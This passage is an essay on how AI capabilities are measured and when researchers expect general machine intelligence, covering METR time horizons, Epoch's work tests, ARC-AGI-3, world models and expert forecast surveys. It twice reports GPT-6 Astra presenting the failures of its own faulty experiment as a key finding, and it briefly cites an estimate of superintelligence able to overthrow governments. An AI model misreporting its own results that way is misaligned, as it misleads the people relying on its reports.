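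From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

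In November, METR published new results on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older rate.

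The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for the tasks, and the doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. But a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

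### Work that needs judgement

METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, because they know little about the project beforehand. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic check for success. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI in one of these tasks, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

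The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by hand against the requirements a colleague's work would have to meet, and a score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round, which covered six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

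Some of the mistakes were basic errors of judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. In November the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to improve a draft by checking it. Research plans have no equivalent of Lean, which can check a model's mathematical proofs.

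The test slightly understates what Epoch can automate, because Hong and her colleagues drop tasks that AI has mastered. For example, they removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a broader criticism using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon predicted from benchmark scores is 33 times the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times Google's. If benchmarks predicted 10 hours, for example, OpenAI's real figure would be about 18 minutes. The benchmark and company figures come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But a one-week horizon doesn't mean that a system can do an employee's week of work.

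### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The team built them from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 percent.

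If a model always failed the same 3 percent of questions, requiring consistency would not lower its score. The drop means that on roughly one question in ten, these models sometimes answer correctly and sometimes don't. People can be careless too, but an employer who automates a task needs to know how often the machine will fail at something simple, and an ordinary test score doesn't show this.

Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text. This is consistent with the model misreading the picture, since careful reasoning from a misreading still gives a wrong answer.

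### Learning after training

Companies cannot simply keep training a chatbot while people use it, because training a network on something new can erase what it learned before. Take a unit that multiplies two inputs by weights of 1 and 1 and adds the results. It has been trained to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Training it to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0) changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3, because the second input is zero. The unit then outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would produce both correct outputs, but training reaches them only if it includes the old example along with the new one.

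In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They taught a network to add 1 to other digits, then to add 2, and it quickly lost the first set of sums. Brains seem to reduce the problem by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and replaying them to the cortex, often during sleep.

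Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that today's systems lack continual learning. Developers train them and then freeze them, he said, whereas he wanted them to keep learning from experience. METR's comparison with new hires fits his complaint, because an employee builds up knowledge of a project over months, while a model without some form of memory starts each job without any knowledge from earlier ones.

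In the same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied to this kind of argument that continual learning might not be a barrier. A model can learn a great deal within one long text, perhaps a million tokens, and broad training may cover much of what an employee learns on the job. Models can also keep notes, and developers release a new version every few months. Notes are good for recording facts, such as a client's dislike of pie charts, but may be worse for skills if Polanyi was right that people know more than they can tell.

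### Learning from few examples

A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. One of his examples was a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours.

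The usual reply is that the teenager starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and that training on text prepares a model in a similar way, so that it can then pick up a new pattern from two or three examples. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Comparing word counts is also slightly misleading, because the model learns chemistry, contract law and fifty languages from its text, and no 13-year-old has learned all of these.

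François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher for using fewer actions. People could solve the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1 percent at launch. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

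Part of this jump came from a change in test conditions. MindStudio, which sells AI tools, says that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in its comparison had less favourable conditions. The team behind the test called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. Still, the test remained one that people passed and machines failed for less than a year, so sceptics who think AI cannot learn new rules from a little experience now need different evidence.

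### Models of the physical world

A world model predicts what will happen next, including what will happen if the system takes a certain action. People use something like a world model to predict that a cup near the edge of a table will fall if someone bumps it.

Yann LeCun thinks that predicting text will not produce a good enough world model, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, that builds them another way. Predicting every dot of a video is hopeless, in his view, because nobody can know how each leaf on a tree will move. His method has three steps:

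1. One network turns each frame into a list of numbers that leaves out unpredictable detail.
2. A second network predicts the next list from the present one and a proposed action.
3. To plan, the system tries out many actions in the model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former team at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of recordings of robots. It could control a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up objects and putting them down elsewhere. This was good evidence that the method works for short, simple actions.

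LeCun also compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 2 million bytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The figure supports his view that text is a narrow source, but it weakens the claim that children learn from very little data. It also leaves unexplained how children born blind, who receive none of this data, still learn to speak and reason.

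Some experiments suggest that a network can build a world model by predicting sequences. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity tracked which pieces were where. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on taxi journeys in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 percent. A network can therefore predict very well from a world model that fails when something changes.

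People who expect scaling to be enough reply that large models now train on pictures and video as well as text. Hassabis takes a middle position and wants to keep language models but combine them with world models. The visual mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* show that training on pictures has not yet solved perception, though misreading a picture is a different failure from not being able to predict what will happen in it.

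### A body

Dreyfus thought that people know what matters partly because they have bodies and needs. Rodney Brooks, who built Genghis, has a more specific concern about robots that learn by watching videos of people: a video doesn't record any of the signals from the hand's roughly 17,000 touch sensors. In January 2026 he predicted that robots in practical use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

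This argument is strong for work such as plumbing and nursing but weak for mathematics, since the systems that proved theorems in 2026 could not handle physical objects. The definition of AGI matters here because a machine might do all of a person's cognitive work and still be unable to fold a shirt.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, said in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say and have no goal in the world against which to judge whether they were right. On this view, a system needs to act, see the consequences and learn from them. This does not require a living body, because software can also provide such feedback. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again, and developers already use such results as rewards in training.

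Models are getting better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on the OSWorld 2.0 test, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. The same models do badly at planning research, possibly because reinforcement learning has been least useful where success is slow to appear or hard to define. A computer responds in seconds, but a new drug or teaching method may take years to show whether it works.

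### Reliable abstraction

Someone who understands a rule can apply it to longer or stranger cases than the examples they have seen. Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do this unreliably and need explicit symbols alongside them. In June 2025 he drew attention to an experiment by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. Models that reasoned at length before answering did well with a few discs but failed completely with around ten, even when the researchers gave them a procedure for solving the puzzle.

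Critics of the experiment pointed out that a complete list of moves for the largest puzzles would exceed the models' length limits, and that models could write a short program that printed the right moves. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The models tested are also old now, and later ones have sustained far longer chains of reasoning. The falling scores on repeated and varied questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are better evidence for Marcus's view, since those questions are short and come from late 2026.

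Marcus regards a model that writes and runs a program as support for his position, because the program supplies the symbols. Others count writing and running programs as one more skill the network learned in training. Both sides agree on what such a system can do but disagree about whether the program or the trained network explains its success. The disagreement matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the system works, but it matters more for tasks that nobody can turn into a program.

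### Which proposals would make AI more like a brain

Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, argues for copying the brain's methods. He thinks that current AI lacks energy efficiency and continuous learning, and that evolution optimised brains for both. In his model, a piece of information is a small set of active neurons, for instance 20 out of 2,000, which allows about 4 × 10^47 different sets. The memory learns by switching connections on, without backpropagation. It can store information after a single exposure and recover a whole set from part of it.

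Overmann calls a small general intelligence built this way a realistic research goal, and expects it to cost less than scaling up today's networks. This is a bold claim for a method tested on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. The method's ability to store a fact at once is useful, but he has not yet shown that it can learn a language or plan an experiment.

The other proposals may be right that current systems lack abilities that people have, but they leave engineers free to provide those abilities without copying biology. Hassabis wants continual learning, which a developer could achieve by mixing old examples with new ones on a GPU. LeCun's networks learn by backpropagation. A robot needs touch sensors, but they do not have to resemble skin. Marcus even favours stored symbols, which critics of early AI said brains do not use.

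### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. If that continues, the brain is one solution among several, and engineers may do better to exploit what computers are good at than to copy it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation, has pointed out that identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then share what they learn by combining the changes to their weights. People have to teach each other in words, and speech carries about 39 bits per second. A network with 100 billion 8-bit weights contains 800 billion bits, which would take about 650 years to send at the speed of speech but two seconds over a fast link between computers in a data centre.

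Running costs are falling too. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of computing a fixed AI task to a quarter or less each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than 1,000 dollars in ten years. They estimate that the total supply of effective computing power, which also reflects rising investment, grows about tenfold a year, whereas brains have no comparable trend.

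These advantages have limits. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may misread the same picture. Copies also help only with work that can be divided. If a tenth of a project has to happen one step after another, a thousand copies can finish it at most ten times faster than one. For the same reason, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

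AI research may show whether continuing with current methods is enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined the work inside one company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That would count against the view that current methods are close to exhausted. But the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusion. Genewein and colleagues take the possibility of rapid progress seriously, but think that current methods may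 equally reach their limits by the end of the decade.

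## When researchers expect general machine cognition

Faster progress inside AI companies has convinced some forecasters that machines will soon do AI research better than people. But researchers have made confident forecasts before. Horgan ended his case against artificial brains with failed forecasts by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky.

### What Simon and Minsky predicted

In November 1957 Simon gave a lecture that he had written with Allen Newell, *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

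- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

None of this had happened by 1967. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. The next year, Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, and an audience in Oregon mistook a program's imitation of Bach for his own work. On a generous reading of what counts as an important theorem and who counts as a critic, three of the four predictions came true after about forty years instead of ten, and the fourth still has not.

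Slow hardware was part of the problem. The IBM 704, one of the best computers of 1957, could add about 12,000 numbers a second, while Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. Even if Simon and Newell had had a good method for playing chess, their predicted date would probably still have been decades too early.

Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". He meant that this would be technically possible, and he expected people to still have jobs. But by 1985 the most admired AI programs were expert systems like MYCIN, which could not examine a sample under a microscope.

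Minsky wrote in *Computation* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Three years later, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky said afterwards that the magazine had misquoted him, so it is fairer to judge him by the 1967 prediction. "A generation" is vague, but thirty years after 1967, no program could reliably answer questions about a children's story.

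Simon and Minsky were wrong about dates, as was Markram, who promised a human brain in ten years. Their record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weak evidence that the goal is impossible, since machines eventually did most of what Simon and Newell had predicted.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and forecasters tended to choose that range regardless of when they were writing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a "moving horizon" but cautions that the data are limited. Forecasters may favor a figure of about twenty years because it is soon enough to be interesting but far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

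### Two questions about the same machines

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about general machine cognition in two ways.

One survey question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 1,714 people gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The other question was about full automation of labour, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 774 people who answered gave it a 50 percent chance by 2116.

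The gap of about 70 years is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that can do everything a surgeon does, better and for less money, can do the surgeon's job. The gap also can't be explained by people always preferring a human priest or juror, because under both definitions respondents were to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, and to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt.

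Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but differences between the questions may have contributed. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

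Another change of wording had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the milestone to become 10, 50 or 90 percent likely. For high-level machine intelligence, answers to the first wording put the 50 percent point 34 years away, and answers to the second put it 17 years away. A single date such as 2047 therefore looks far more precise than the opinions behind it.

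The expected date barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060). It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Later surveys of experts

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

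This figure is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far off. A researcher could doubt scaling and still expect a new method to succeed within five years, or trust scaling and expect it to take fifty. "Current approaches" has also become harder to interpret, because developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, and respondents might disagree about whether that counts as scaling up.

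A panel that did give dates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here meant a commercially available system that met two conditions:

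- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The 2050 figure comes from 205 experts, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

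The condition makes the dates sound earlier than they are. Take a forecaster who holds all the median expert's views. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 percent,

which is halfway between the 50 percent point in 2050 and the 75 percent point in 2065. This forecaster's unconditional even-chance date is therefore about 2057.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this when they expect AGI, since someone could reasonably hold that view while expecting it in 2030 or in 2060.

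### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the AI 2027 scenario, gives some of the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They roughly mean AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

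Their biggest single piece of evidence was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the causes multiply, AI's share comes to

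2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues use the same figure of 1.7. They consider this a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on how many experiments a company's chips can run, and making employees more productive does not give them more chips.

They then extended several trends. For example, the trend in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, suggested July or September 2027, while the trend in how much more productive people say AI makes them suggested mid-2028. The group also selected, from its existing computer model of AI progress, only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027.

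That last result calls for caution. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. Keeping only the runs that match it therefore means relying on a few extreme runs of a model that had just predicted badly. The trends are also not fully independent evidence, because several use information from the same company.

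The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. If the overall acceleration were 1.4 instead of 2, AI's share would be about 1.3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic would not let it publish had more than one plausible interpretation.

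People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, but METR saw reasons to doubt the size of these gains. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no sign that people have become better at judging how much the tools help them.

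AI progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method like this may give one large boost and then no more. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025.

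The idea that AI research is close to automation has spread beyond a small group of forecasters. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict. In an interview reported in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

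### Whether AI research can run away

These early dates depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose that the next step of progress takes 12 months, and that each later step of the same size takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than 1, any number of steps fits into

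12 / (1 − r) months.

The total time is two years if r is 0.5 and ten years if r is 0.9. If r is 1.1, each step takes longer than the last, so progress slows down. Real progress would eventually hit some limit, but a modest change in r makes the difference between explosive and disappointing progress.

Better AI researchers lower r, but it rises if the remaining ideas are harder to find or if experiments need more chips than a company has. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models the first of these problems by making progress harder as a research method nears its limits. Genewein and colleagues list other obstacles to progress. Developers may be unable to produce good enough feedback and tests quickly enough, and AI cannot speed up making chips as much as it speeds up writing code.

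Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop is strong enough. He discusses this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They consider a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

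Erdil is the sceptic in that conversation, but he expects full automation ten years before the median LEAP expert expects AGI, even though full automation is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition of AGI. He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, a large online video game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Critics also question whether AI can tell good AI research from bad. One critic, Cindy Wu, argued that a system can only improve its score on a measure that somebody has defined, and that defining good measures is most of the work. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the conversation and expects superintelligence by 2030, replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has some good measures. A developer can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or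 how fast it masters an unfamiliar game. He adds that improvements made for one task tend to help with others. For example, the type of network behind chatbots was designed for translation and turned out to be good at much else.

Patel is right that such measures exist, but Wu's objection still holds, because a system can score very well on a broad measure and still lack the judgement a researcher needs. GPT-6 Astra did almost perfectly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, yet it reported the failures of its own faulty experiment as a key finding.

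Lee and Thompson (2026) list what would have to be true for self-improvement to be near in *The five most important debates in AI right now*. AI would have to write better code every few months, move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and take over engineers' work without any loss of quality. Researchers at the companies would also have to judge its work better than the best human programmers' work, and outside evaluators would have to agree. AI's code is plainly improving at that pace. The poor results on Epoch's research tasks are evidence against the claim that AI can already take over open-ended research, although the companies have stronger models that outsiders have not tested.

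Other sceptics think mainly about machines with bodies. In 2018 Rodney Brooks predicted that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048. His prediction could prove right even if AI did all office work by 2035.

### How recent forecasts have turned out

Simon and Minsky expected too much, but recent forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

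Todd himself underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. One of his mistakes was to think in percentage points. If a score has doubled from 2 to 4 percent, a steady trend may double it again to 8, but someone thinking in percentage points expects 6.

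The LEAP panel had a similar experience. In spring 2026 it forecast the longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability that METR would find by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours.

The least accurate forecast was in mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. As Todd reports, their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, less than two years after the survey. Because Alpöge guided the work, a strict judge might require a proof with no human help, but even by that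 standard a date in the 2050s seems much too late.

In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat, researchers put such a result 27 years away, in about 2050. Fourteen months later, they put it four years further off. Experts on the LEAP panel disagreed widely in 2025 about whether AI would solve one of these problems by 2040. The most confident quarter gave it a chance of at least 81 percent, and the least confident quarter gave it at most 30 percent.

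The misses that Todd describes do not show that every AGI forecast is decades too late. They are not independent, because many have the same cause: progress sped up after 2024, and forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last. Mathematics also suited AI unusually well because a program can check a proof. Forecasters who predicted little change in employment or total economic output by now have been right. Earlier surveys erred in the other direction, since researchers moved 15 of 18 milestones later and 3 earlier between 2016 and 2022.

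### Why the answers differ

Forecasters often give different dates because they are predicting different things.

| Source | Who and when | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* | Metaculus, February 2026 | AI passes four tests, including one with a robot | 2033 |
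| Patel | Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if AGI comes by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if AGI comes by 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | AI authors, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
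| Grace and colleagues | AI authors, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of hundreds of people. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, considers Metaculus's four-test definition of AGI both too strict and too loose. A system that did every office job would not qualify if it could not control a robot, while one that passed all four tests might be unable to carry out a long project or discover anything new.

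Definitions don't fully explain the different dates. LEAP's should be easier to meet than doing every task, because it covers only non-physical work and has a looser cost limit. The panel also answered after more than two years of rapid progress, yet its experts gave a later date than the AI authors surveyed in 2023. Part of the reason may be that most of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, which could take years after the first such system appears. Differences in who answered probably explain the rest.

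Each group of forecasters has weaknesses. Published AI researchers understand the technology, but a specialist in one kind of algorithm may never have thought hard about the whole field. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but it could do so within two years. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly by predicting near-term political and economic events, and may know little about AI. The heads of AI companies see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also need to attract investors. Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, which may be why they chose to forecast it. 80,000 Hours concludes that expert opinion can neither confirm nor rule out that AGI will arrive in the next few years.

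Researchers' forecasts also vary with where they studied, even though all of them are forecasting the same technology. In all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compared, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who studied in North America.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. LEAP's experts gave their dates months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic, so they could not take either into account. Some forecasters respond to such news much more than others. Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, but moved that date to 2027 within three months. LEAP's panel rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later, and the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. New evidence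 does not always bring the date closer. Metaculus forecasters had put AGI about 50 years away in 2020, but in the year to February 2026 they pushed their even-chance date back by two years, to a later date.
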